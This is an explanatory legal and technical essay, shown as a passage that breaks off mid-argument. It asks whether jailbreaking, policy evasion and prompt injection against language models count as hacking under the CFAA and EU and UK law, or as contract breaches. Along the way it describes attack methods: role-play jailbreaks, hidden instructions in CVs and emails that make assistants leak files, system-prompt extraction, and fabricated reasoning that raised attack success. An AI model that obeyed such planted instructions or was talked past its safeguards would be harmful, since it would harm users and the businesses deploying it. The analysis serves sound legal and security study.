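# Jailbreaks, policy evasion and prompt injection: policy violation, contract breach or security incident?

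## The acts in question and the rules they break

Jailbreaking and prompt injection are ways of making an artificial intelligence (AI) model do what its maker, or the business that runs it, has forbidden. A person may do this through conversation with the model, or by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read later. The targets are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting one small piece (a token) at a time. These models answer questions in chatbots like ChatGPT and also work as agents, using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Lawyers, security engineers and AI companies disagree about whether these acts are breaches of computer security, breaches of contract or neither.

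### Usage policies

A usage policy is a provider's rules on what people may use its model for, and it normally binds users by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover the chatbot Claude, make the usage policy part of a contract that a person accepts by opening the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT, take effect in the same way.

Most of the rules concern harmful ends, such as weapons, fraud or breaking into computers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also forbid getting round the protections built into their products, but each classifies the act differently. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists it under abuse of the company's platform, next to ban evasion and unpaid use, and covers attacks on computer systems under a separate heading. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, include "circumventing our safeguards" in a list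 of rules for protecting people, near real-money gambling. Only Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) treats the circumvention of safety filters as compromising the security of a service. These headings do not determine how the law classifies the act, but the companies evidently do not share a view of what it is.

### Safeguards, and why a model can be talked past them

A safeguard is anything that makes a model decline or block a forbidden request. The most basic kind comes from training. Developers first train a model on a huge body of internet text, from which it learns harmful abilities as well as useful ones. They then tune it on high-quality sample answers and on people's comparisons between answers, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A second model learns from the comparisons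 to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the language model further to give answers that the second model scores highly. Developers also use this tuning to teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Other safeguards operate outside the model. The business that builds an application can write a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before every conversation and is usually hidden from users. Filters, often language models themselves, check the user's input or the model's output and can end the exchange. Finally, providers check accounts. Google keeps the prompts and outputs that pass through its Gemini programming interface for 55 days to look for violations, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of breaking the rules, or slow, suspend or end their access. Security professionals and life scientists can apply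 for looser safeguards through its verification programmes. Anthropic also tells users that running into a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

None of this can guarantee that an attack will fail, because a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. Older software can be made to keep the two separate. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers learned to prevent it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will treat whatever arrives in the field as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explained that this fix does not carry over because inside a language model there is no such thing as an instruction or a piece of data,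 "only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark some text as more authoritative and train the model to give it priority, but the underlying technology still does not separate instructions from data.

Providers label each stretch of text with a role, such as the user's message or a tool's output. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes to measure which role a model's internal state assigns to a passage, and found that the passage's style mattered more than its label. Untrusted text that imitated a trusted source occupied the same region of the model's internal representation as text from that source. When the researchers inserted fabricated reasoning written in the style of a model's own, attacks on leading models succeeded 60% of the time, compared with almost never without it. Rewording the fabricated reasoning to remove that style but keep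 its meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

Refusal is also probabilistic. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks among them with some randomness. Safety training makes a refusal much more likely when a request resembles those used in training, but other continuations remain possible. A new wording, or sometimes just another try, can therefore produce an answer that the first attempt did not. Those who treat getting past a safeguard as a security breach have to decide how strong the safeguard must be for this to resemble breaking in.

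### The acts

A jailbreak is input from a model's own user that gets the model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. Suppose a children's storytelling app runs on a model trained not to swear. A user asks the model to play a foul-mouthed pirate, and it swears. NIST sorts manual jailbreak techniques into two families. The first makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe, as the pirate request does. The second puts a request into a form that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a rarely used language.

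Policy evasion means using a system in a forbidden way without defeating any safeguard. For example, a pupil tells a homework assistant that a teacher is asking, and receives the answer key that the assistant gives to teachers. Splitting a task across several accounts so that no single conversation looks suspicious is also evasion. Evasion can be hard to tell from jailbreaking, since *SoK* (Rababah, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks through prompts, counts several kinds of pretending as jailbreak techniques. The difference depends on how the safeguard was meant to work. If the designers wanted teachers to have the answers, the safeguard worked as intended but on false information, and the pupil evaded the policy. If they wanted nobody to have the answers and the claim to be a teacher got the model to release them anyway, the pupil jailbroke it.

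In a direct prompt injection, the user overrides the instructions of the application's developer. For example, a user tells a translation app to write a limerick instead of translating, and it does. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, borrow a formal definition that also covers attacks by outsiders. An application has an instruction prompt *X*, data *d* and a target task *t*. The attacker changes *d* so that the application performs another task, *t′*, instead of *t*. The definition does not require *t′* to be harmful or even something the model would normally refuse, and the limerick would be acceptable in any general chatbot.

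In indirect prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. The standard example is a job applicant who adds a line in white text to a CV, telling any recruitment software to recommend the candidate. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, but the software reads the hidden line and sends the applicant through to interview. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a deceived model can do. NIST adds that in many cases the person harmed is the model's own user.

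System-prompt extraction is getting a model to reveal its hidden standing instructions. For example, a visitor to a supermarket's recipe assistant might ask it to repeat everything it was told before the conversation began, and learn that it must always recommend the shop's own brand. NIST cites research in which a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and data. The instructions may be trivial, or a business may have spent real money developing them and regard them as a trade secret.

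### A term with several meanings

Writers use "prompt injection" in conflicting ways. Willison, who named the attack in 2022, complained in the post *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people kept using one term for the other. Willison (2024) reserves "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, and calls an attack on a model's safety training a jailbreak. Sander Schulhoff of the teaching site Learn Prompting admitted in 2024 that he had thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison found the same error in an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy. The 2025 edition places jailbreaks and direct prompt injections under a broader term, "direct prompting attack", though its pages on defences still use "direct prompt injection" for both.

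The companies have not settled on a usage either. Anthropic lists both jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples of instructing a model to produce harmful outputs. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* uses "prompt injections" for users' attempts to get round safety protections, which Willison would call jailbreaks. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines prompt injection as any prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, according to SC Media. By that definition, both a user's request to ignore the safety rules and an instruction hidden in a document count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP has again ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk in applications built on language models, but because the definition is so broad, the ranking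 is poor evidence that jailbreaking a chatbot is a security matter. Below, "jailbreak" always means a user defeating safeguards, and "prompt injection" is labelled "direct" or "indirect" where the difference matters.

Even when people agree on the terms, they can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut them down for every customer to comply. According to the company's statement, which Willison reproduced, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed the government's report, saw no bypass in it. The model had refused to review some code for security problems and had then agreed to repair the same code, which is what defenders need it to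 do. Anthropic referred to a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The dispute was over what the safeguard should have stopped, which a technical definition can't settle.

### What security people protect

A security incident is usually defined as an event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data, though the wording varies between laws. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data. Integrity means that data and programs are not changed without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone cross a security boundary.

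Indirect prompt injection fits easily into the scheme of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Hidden instructions can make an assistant leak a document, distort a summary or get stuck in a pointless task, and NIST lists attacks of all these kinds (with "privacy" in place of confidentiality). Jailbreaks fit badly, and there are two defensible ways to classify them. NIST gives them a separate category, "misuse enablement", for attempts to circumvent the restrictions an owner has placed on a system's use. On this reading, a jailbreak can succeed completely without affecting any of the three properties. Palit and Woods instead count tricking a model into producing objectionable content as an attack on integrity, because the owner can no longer trust the output.

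### Six test cases

Six situations cover most of the ground on which the arguments differ.

1. The coaxed chatbot. A user with a legitimate account persuades a public chatbot to write text that its training should make it refuse. This breaks the rules of all three companies. The text goes only to the person who asked for it, and nobody else's data or account comes into it.

2. The false professional. A user gets answers meant for licensed pharmacists by posing as one. The check works as its designers intended, on a false statement. Anthropic forbids misrepresenting professional credentials, whatever happens to the safeguards.

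3. The extracted system prompt. A customer gets a shop's assistant to recite its hidden instructions. The loser is the shop, which may have rented the model from another company. OpenAI expressly forbids extracting a model's "protected reasoning" but has no rule that names system prompts, so its general ban on circumventing safeguards would have to do the work.

4. The poisoned email. An outsider writes to someone whose AI assistant reads the mailbox. Instructions buried in the message make the assistant send private files to the outsider. The mailbox's owner has broken no rule, and the outsider may never have agreed to the provider's terms.

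5. The stolen keys. An account key is a secret string that identifies a paying customer's software to the provider. A thief uses one to run models at the customer's expense and switches off the content filters that the account controls. Here there is a theft of credentials before anyone has typed a prompt.

6. The break-in. A user jailbreaks a model and sets it to work as an agent that enters another company's network. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a rule against attacking other people's systems, separate from the rule on safeguards. The company attacked may have no dealings with the provider at all.

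### Three labels

A jailbreak, policy evasion or prompt injection might be classed as a security breach, a breach of contract, or neither, in which case it is a safety failure for the developer to correct. If it is a security breach, the person responsible may face prosecution or a lawsuit under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and the affected organisation may have to inform regulators and customers. If it is a breach of contract, the matter is private, and the provider can close the account and, if it can show a loss, sue. If it is neither, the user may not be liable to anyone, and attention shifts to the company whose model failed. Insurers have to choose among the same labels when deciding whether to pay a claim, as do researchers deciding whether it is safe to test a model without permission.

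## When US law treats going beyond permission as hacking

The CFAA is section 1030 of Title 18 of the US Code, which covers crimes and criminal procedure. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to protect only computers that held national security or financial information or that the government ran. It has since extended the Act to almost every computer on the internet, including the servers that run language models. A stranger who enters such a server with a stolen password commits a crime on any reading of the Act. Courts have had much more trouble with people who are allowed to use a computer but do something on it that its owner forbids, as most people who jailbreak a chatbot do.

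### The words of the statute

Paragraph (a)(2) is the provision most likely to apply to a jailbreaker, because it requires neither damage nor fraud. It covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access ..." certain information. That includes financial records, information from federal agencies and "information from any protected computer", a category that covers nearly everything else.

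A prosecutor has to prove each part. The access must be intentional. Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to avoid punishing people who stumble into someone else's files, according to the Senate report that the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, cited in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Access means entering a computer system or a part of it, such as a folder or database. A protected computer is one "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", which in practice means any computer connected to the internet. The person must also obtain information, and the basic offence sets no minimum value for it. These parts would be fairly easy to prove in a case about a chatbot, whose servers are online and whose answers are information, so the dispute would be about permission.

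The Act defines "exceeds authorized access" in paragraph (e)(6), but it does not define access "without authorization". To exceed authorized access is to "access a computer with authorization" and to "use such access to obtain or ..." that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The Act also leaves "entitled" undefined, so the definition does not settle whether entitlement comes from a login screen, an employer's handbook or the terms of a website.

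A first offence under (a)(2) carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, was furthering another crime or a tort (a civil wrong), or took information worth more than $5,000. Victims can also sue if they meet conditions such as a minimum loss.

Paragraph (a)(5)(A) is a separate offence that does not require access. It covers a person who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so intentionally causes damage without authorization. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. An outsider whose hidden instructions make an email assistant delete a mailbox could fit that description. If the instructions only make the assistant send copies of files to the outsider, the paragraph fits badly, because the definition of damage leaves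 out confidentiality. It fits even worse when a user coaxes a chatbot into producing objectionable output, because the model's program and data stay as they were. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the output is itself a loss of integrity, as Palit and Woods classify it.

### The cases before 2021

The first federal appeal on the meaning of authorization concerned a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it in November 1988 to show how weak security was on the early internet. The worm got into computers through errors in two programs, one for sending mail and one for looking up other users. It also guessed passwords and used a feature that let trusted machines connect without one. It copied itself faster than he expected, and machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research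 centres. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

Morris had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail to other machines on the network. The defence argued that releasing the worm therefore at most exceeded authorized access, while the offence charged covered only access without authorization. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction. The court wrote that Morris had not used the mail and lookup programs "in any way related to their intended function" but had found holes in them that led into other computers. The worm had also guessed passwords to get into machines where Morris had no account.

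The point about intended function comes closest, of the reasoning in these cases, to describing a jailbreak. A user who gets forbidden text by asking for a pirate's dialogue is also exploiting a feature for something its designers did not intend. But the court also relied on the fact that Morris got into other people's computers, while a jailbreaker usually stays in their own conversation.

Prosecutors later tried to convict someone for breaking a website's terms of service. Lori Drew had helped create a MySpace profile for an invented 16-year-old boy. The people behind the profile used it to befriend and then reject a 13-year-old neighbour of Drew's, who killed herself. MySpace's terms required truthful profiles, and a jury convicted Drew of the misdemeanour form of the (a)(2) offence under the CFAA. In *United States v. Drew* (2009), Judge George Wu of the US District Court for the Central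 District of California accepted that an owner can set conditions of access in written terms, as did most courts that had considered the point. But he acquitted Drew because prosecuting someone for breaking a site's terms would violate the constitutional rule that a criminal law must make clear what it forbids, known as the void-for-vagueness doctrine.

Wu's reasoning, quoted at length in Reason's *Federal Judge Repudiates Thomas O'Brien's MySpace Hoax*, put the government in a dilemma. If only some violations make access criminal, users have to guess which ones, but if every violation does, the statute becomes "incredibly overbroad". Members would also have to reread the terms at every login in case MySpace had changed them. *Lori Drew Criminal Case Ends With a Whimper*, on Eric Goldman's blog, observed that the government's theory would bring private rules into criminal law even though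 nobody had drafted them with the precision it requires. Orin Kerr, a law professor who represented Drew, noted in *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) that MySpace's own co-founder had given a false age on the profile that greeted every new member. AI companies' usage policies are open to the same objections because they are also broad and subject to revision.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reached a similar result by interpreting the statute itself. David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and wanted to start a rival. Former colleagues who still worked there downloaded contacts from a confidential database for the new business. They were allowed to use the database, but company policy forbade them to disclose its contents. In *Nosal I* (2012), the court held that they had not exceeded authorized access, because the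 phrase concerns limits on getting information, not on using it. Appeals courts elsewhere had disagreed. As Judge Marsha Berzon described the split in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the First Circuit had held that breaking a confidentiality agreement could make access unauthorized, and the Eleventh had held that breaking an employer's rules on using a database could do so too.

In *Nosal II* (2016), the colleagues had left too, and the company had cancelled their logins. They kept using the database with the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to it. The Ninth Circuit held that this was access without authorization, because the company had withdrawn its permission and an employee could not restore it by lending a password. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, warning that the ruling put ordinary people who share passwords at risk of prosecution.

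In the same year the court decided *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together in one place. Users gave it their Facebook passwords, and it sent promotional messages through their accounts. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Power Ventures evaded the block and continued. The court held that breaking a website's terms "without more" does not violate the CFAA, but that continuing after the letter did, even though the users had consented. It compared the users to someone who lends a friend the key to a safe-deposit box. The bank can still refuse entry if the friend arrives with a shotgun. The court added that evading an IP block would not be enough on its own, because a person who is blocked may not realise that the owner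 has withdrawn permission.

These rulings give an AI company a better case against a user it has banned by name than against one who has only broken its policy. They are also relevant to the stolen account key, because the thief resembles the former employees in *Nosal II*, except that nobody lent the thief the key.

Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, computer scientists at Northeastern University, planned to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms prohibited. They sued before anyone had prosecuted them, arguing that the threat of prosecution violated their right to free speech. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), Judge John Bates of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., concluded that the plan would not violate the CFAA, so he did not decide the constitutional question. He reasoned that terms of service give people poor notice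 of what is criminal, and that enforcing them through the CFAA would let each website decide what counts as a crime. He held that access is unauthorized only when a person gets past a barrier that checks who they are, such as a password.

### Van Buren and the gates

The Supreme Court first interpreted the Act in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. On 3 June the Court overturned his conviction under the Act by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*).

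Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as referring to the circumstances, meaning that Van Buren was not entitled to obtain the record in that way, for that purpose. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained that the Court objected to this reading because it would bring in any limit on a person's conduct from any source, including a private agreement. The Court read "so" as referring to the words just before it, which describe using a computer that one may access. Under the Court's reading, a person who may obtain a record through the computer does not exceed authorized access by obtaining it for a bad reason.

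The Act's history supported the Court's reading. The 1984 version expressly covered people who used permitted access for purposes outside that permission, and Congress removed those words in 1986. Barrett also wrote that if breaking any computer-use policy is a crime, then "millions of otherwise law-abiding citizens are criminals". Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that entitlement ordinarily depends on circumstances. His example was a parking valet, who may drive a customer's car to a parking space but may not take it for a joyride.

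Barrett summed up the majority's reading as a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and the same is true of particular areas within it. Someone who enters the system without permission acts without authorization. Someone who is allowed into the system but enters an area closed to them, such as another person's files, exceeds authorized access. Van Buren had permission to enter the database, so he did not exceed authorized access by breaking the rule about police work.

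The Court did not say what counts as a gate. In footnote 8 it declined to decide whether the inquiry "turns only on technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" or also on limits in contracts and policies. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, found this puzzling because the Court had just refused to let a workplace policy decide the case. The next footnote suggests a technological test, since it connects authorization with authentication, the process of checking that a user's credentials entitle them to access. Kerr, who had urged the Court in a brief to adopt a code-based test, argued in *Focusing the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that the opinion gives lower courts ample grounds to adopt an authentication test but does not require one.

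Others also expected contracts to play a small part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, pointed to the Court's refusal to distinguish a rule against using a database for private purposes from a rule against using information from the database for private purposes. The government had wanted the first to count as a limit on access. The refusal suggests that a company cannot create a gate just by rewording its terms. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* also predicted a narrow reading, but described it as unsettled whether terms of service or a letter telling someone to stop could close a gate.

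### Real barriers and speed bumps

In *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr starts from trespass on land to explain what should count as a gate. Physical trespass statutes give little detail about when entry is lawful, and people rely on shared understandings of places. Anyone may enter a flower shop through its unlocked front door during opening hours, but they may not climb in through a window, enter a back room marked for employees, or use a lost key they have found. Such understandings have not yet settled online, so Kerr argues that judges should choose the rule with the best consequences and let habits form around it.

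Kerr would treat the web as public by default, because a web server ordinarily responds to anyone who requests a page. He regards many of the obstacles that site owners put up as "speed bumps", which slow people down without making their entry a trespass. Terms of use are one example, because a site that relies on them lets everyone in and merely attaches conditions. A newspaper's limit on free articles is another if readers can reset it by clearing their browser. Kerr also includes IP blocks, because people's addresses change often in ordinary use. Judge Charles Breyer had taken the opposite view of IP blocks in a case between the advertising site Craigslist and 3Taps, a company that copied its listings. He called such a block "a real barrier" and a clear signal that the person was no longer welcome.

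Kerr considered the CAPTCHA a close case. The test asks visitors to type distorted letters to keep out automated programs. It looks like a password gate, but the site shows the password to everyone. Kerr concluded that a program that solves the test does not trespass.

On this theory, a real barrier requires authentication. The owner limits access to particular people and checks that the visitor is one of them. Someone can get past such a barrier by guessing a password or hijacking the cookie that keeps another person logged in. Kerr also counts SQL injection as getting past a barrier, because the attacker exploits a flaw to reach a private database behind the site, even though they use an ordinary browser and form.

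In 2003, Kerr had proposed that access is unauthorized when someone circumvents a restriction in code by tricking the computer into giving them greater privileges. That test would help a prosecutor of jailbreakers. Kerr later replaced it with a test based on authentication because it proved too hard to tell when someone had circumvented code.

Public opinion is a poor guide to what the law should count as unauthorized computer use. Kerr cites a survey by Matthew Kugler, who described the facts of computer-misuse cases to 593 American adults. They rated most of the conduct as unauthorized, even checking the weather on an employer's computer. Yet 60% thought checking the weather deserved no punishment, and another 32% would have treated it like a parking offence. Kerr takes this as a reason not to leave the meaning of authorization to juries. The results also mean that a jury might readily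 call a jailbreak unauthorized without thinking it a crime.

The first major appeal after *Van Buren* used Kerr's distinction. HiQ, a data company, copied public LinkedIn profiles with automated programs and sold employers predictions about which staff might leave. In 2017 LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter demanding that it stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit, divided computers into those open to the public, those that require permission the user has, and those that require permission the user lacks. Public profiles fell into the first group, and the gates test did not apply to them because LinkedIn had "erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". LinkedIn's letter therefore did not have the effect of Facebook's letter to Power Ventures, which had been collecting password-protected data.

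The ruling was preliminary. Berzon found only that hiQ had raised "serious questions", which was enough to keep an injunction in place while the case continued. She noted that companies in LinkedIn's position might still sue for breach of contract or trespass to property. In November 2022, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000.

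### What federal prosecutors will charge

The question left open in footnote 8 matters less to federal prosecutors than to private plaintiffs, because the Justice Department has largely answered it for its own purposes. *9-48.000*, the part of the department's manual that deals with the CFAA, has contained a charging policy since May 2022. The policy was still in place, unrevised, in May 2026.

Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas such as files, folders or user accounts. The person must have been allowed into some areas and unconditionally barred from others, must have entered a barred area, and must have known the facts that made that entry unauthorized. The prosecution must also serve the Justice Department's goals, which concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability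 of stored information.

The department will not prosecute someone solely for breaking the terms of a web service that is open to the general public. The service can charge for registration, but people must be able to register "without human intervention". An ordinary ChatGPT or Claude account fits that description. The policy's examples include using a pseudonym on a social network and creating fictional accounts on hiring sites, so they cover much of what Drew did and what the *Sandvig* researchers wanted to do. The department also will not argue that a person's permission ended automatically when they broke a rule. If the owner later revokes permission expressly, for instance in a letter the person receives and understands, any further access counts as unauthorized.

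Two parts of the policy are less favorable to jailbreakers. First, contracts still count if they bar a person from particular files, folders, databases or accounts in all circumstances, although the department does not explain how this exception fits with its requirement that code divide the computer. Second, a technical barrier does not have to be strong, so a defendant could not escape a charge just by showing that it was easy to bypass. In the department's experience, technology "all too often 'permits' the defendant's illegal access".

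The policy also directs prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the person was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* described this as the first such direction. The research must consist solely of testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability", in a way designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owner does not qualify. People who test chatbots for jailbreaks therefore have a reason to want a jailbreak to count as a security flaw, even though that label makes the CFAA more relevant to them.

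All this is guidance for federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court, a later administration could withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing under the Act.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law deals more directly with the question in footnote 8. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally accesses all or part of an information system "without right" and "by infringing a security measure", at least when the case is not minor. The preamble adds that breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if it is the only basis for prosecution. The directive sets a minimum, so national laws can go further. It also doesn't define "security measure", so a court would still have to decide whether a model's training to refuse is one.

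Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no such requirement. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform any function with intent to get access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. Under section 17, authorization depends on whether someone entitled to control access had consented to access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the Act to an American Express employee who was allowed to open some customers' accounts but had opened others. The judges held that permission to see some data was not permission to see similar data elsewhere in the system. In an earlier case resembling *Van Buren*, two police officers had got an operator to look up cars on the police computer for private reasons, and the High Court held that this was not an offence. The House of Lords criticised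 the High Court's reasoning but thought the result was probably right, because the operator had authority to run the search. A provider that consents only to harmless prompts might argue that a jailbreak is access of a different kind, and in Britain it would not have to show that the user broke through anything.

### A model that is open to the user but told to refuse

None of these American cases involved a chatbot that is open to everyone but refuses some requests. The gates test depends on which areas of a computer are closed to a person, and a chatbot's forbidden answers are not in a separate area in any ordinary sense. The model computes permitted and forbidden text from the same set of numbers, which it uses for every user's prompts. The definition of exceeding authorized access refers to information "in the computer", but a forbidden answer does not exist until someone obtains it.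 On this view, the user who coaxes the chatbot is in Van Buren's position because they got something improper from a system they were free to enter.

A prosecutor could reply that the definition refers to information, not folders, and that what a model learned in training is in the computer in some form. This argument is stronger for a hidden system prompt, which is a specific text that a developer stored and meant to keep from users. It is strongest when a manipulated model outputs another customer's files, because ordinary access controls separate customers' accounts and the result would be the same as in a conventional break-in.

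It is also unclear whether a refusal is a gate or a speed bump. A refusal is technological, so a court could treat it as a gate without relying on a contract. But most safeguards check what a person asks for, not who they are. On Kerr's theory, that makes them resemble a CAPTCHA, which everyone faces and anyone can pass by entering the right words. The comparison is imperfect, because a CAPTCHA shows people the answer, while a model's developers do not want anyone to find the wording that works. SQL injection also depends on finding the right words, and Kerr calls it trespass, but those words give access to a private database.

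Verification programmes like Anthropic's strengthen the analogy with a password. If the same request succeeds from an approved account and fails from an ordinary one, the provider is checking identity, and a jailbreaker who gets the answer from an ordinary account has obtained something reserved for approved users. The provider might then have the stronger case under Kerr's test, if a court accepted that a looser set of refusals is an "area" of the computer.

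Intent would also be hard to prove. Facebook's letter made clear to Power Ventures that it did not have permission, and the Justice Department wants evidence that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. A model's refusal gives less clear notice, because another try may succeed and Anthropic tells users that a block does not necessarily mean they broke a rule. A user could say that they asked and the system agreed. Kerr quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann's point that this defence is available in any CFAA case: "You say I shouldn't have done it, but the computer said I could!" It failed for Morris, whose worm also went only where flawed software let it go. But mail programs in 1988 did not evaluate requests before granting them, and no court in these cases had to decide whether a program that does so can give permission on its owner's behalf. Amazon raised a related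 problem when it sued Perplexity over a shopping agent, because in that case the program was the one seeking access.

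## The view that getting past safeguards is a security breach

Ido Kilovaty, a law professor at the University of Arkansas, argues that the CFAA already makes some jailbreaks a crime. He makes this argument in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, and in *Hacking Generative AI* (2025), a law review article. He calls the act "prompt injection", but most of his examples are jailbreaks, in which a chatbot's own user gets it to explain how to build a bomb or hotwire a car.

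### From a refusal to a crime

Kilovaty reads the gates test from *Van Buren* as a test about code, under which the gate is down if code stops a person from reaching certain data or performing a certain action. He writes that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content, so a user who knowingly gets around that code has gone past a gate that is down. He thinks the output is information obtained from a protected computer, and that it makes little difference whether the computer had stored the text or composed it in reply to the prompt.

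The wording of a prompt can show that the user acted intentionally. In Kilovaty's example, a model refused to write a social media post encouraging drunk driving, but drafted it after researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate the model. Nobody types such a string by accident, although Kilovaty accepts that ordinary users sometimes get round a safeguard without meaning to.

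Kilovaty uses SQL injection as a precedent because, like a jailbreak, it makes a machine do something that code normally prevents. Kerr calls SQL injection "unauthorized and illegal", and Kilovaty sees a strong case for treating jailbreaks the same way. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service, has tried a similar theory in court. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, the company dropped a trade-secret claim over prompts sent to its system and rebuilt the case around unauthorized access.

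### Whether a safeguard closes off part of a computer

Kilovaty describes the restrictions on a model as "hard-coded", which is misleading for the most basic safeguard, the model's trained refusals. Training only makes a refusal likely, and the model produces it in the same way as any other answer. On this description, a user who gets past the safeguard has asked for something and received one of several possible replies, without breaking through a barrier.

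Filters outside the model fit his account better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters built at Anthropic. A detector that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a second stage, which includes a separate language model. The system checks the answer against the question while the model is still writing, so it can catch a reply that would look harmless on its own. The filter is an identifiable component whose only purpose is to stop certain exchanges. Someone who disguises a request to get it past the filter has circumvented code in a fairly ordinary sense.

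The *Van Buren* test also requires an area that the gate closes off, and Claude Fable 5 is the strongest example for Kilovaty's argument. When its filters detect a request about hacking, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill. A successful jailbreaker gets an answer from Fable 5 that should have come from the weaker model. A prosecutor could call Fable 5's hacking ability a part of the system that ordinary customers may not enter. But those customers use Fable 5 for nearly everything else, so they already have access to the model.

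Kilovaty's two publications also describe the offence differently. The essay calls a jailbreak access "without authorization", while the abstract of the article calls it access "in excess of authorization". After *Van Buren*, the first description fits an outsider with no right to enter the system at all, rather than a person with a chatbot account. The second fits the account holder better, and the article identifies the off-limits area as "portions of the AI" that the developers did not open to the attacker. But the second description also brings in the Act's definition of exceeding authorized access, which makes the next step of the argument harder.

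### Text that did not exist before the request

The basic offence refers to "information from any protected computer", and Kilovaty is probably right that this wording covers newly generated text. Ordinary databases also compute answers. An intruder who queries a payroll system for the average salary in a department may get a figure that appears in none of its tables, and it would be strange if the figure's absence from the tables were a defence.

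The definition of exceeding authorized access is narrower, because the information must be "in the computer". The average salary easily meets this test, since it comes from records that were closed to the intruder. A chatbot's forbidden answer doesn't come from such records, and the model may have learned much of it from public web pages. A prosecutor would have to identify which information in the machine was closed to the user, and could at best name a set of topics.

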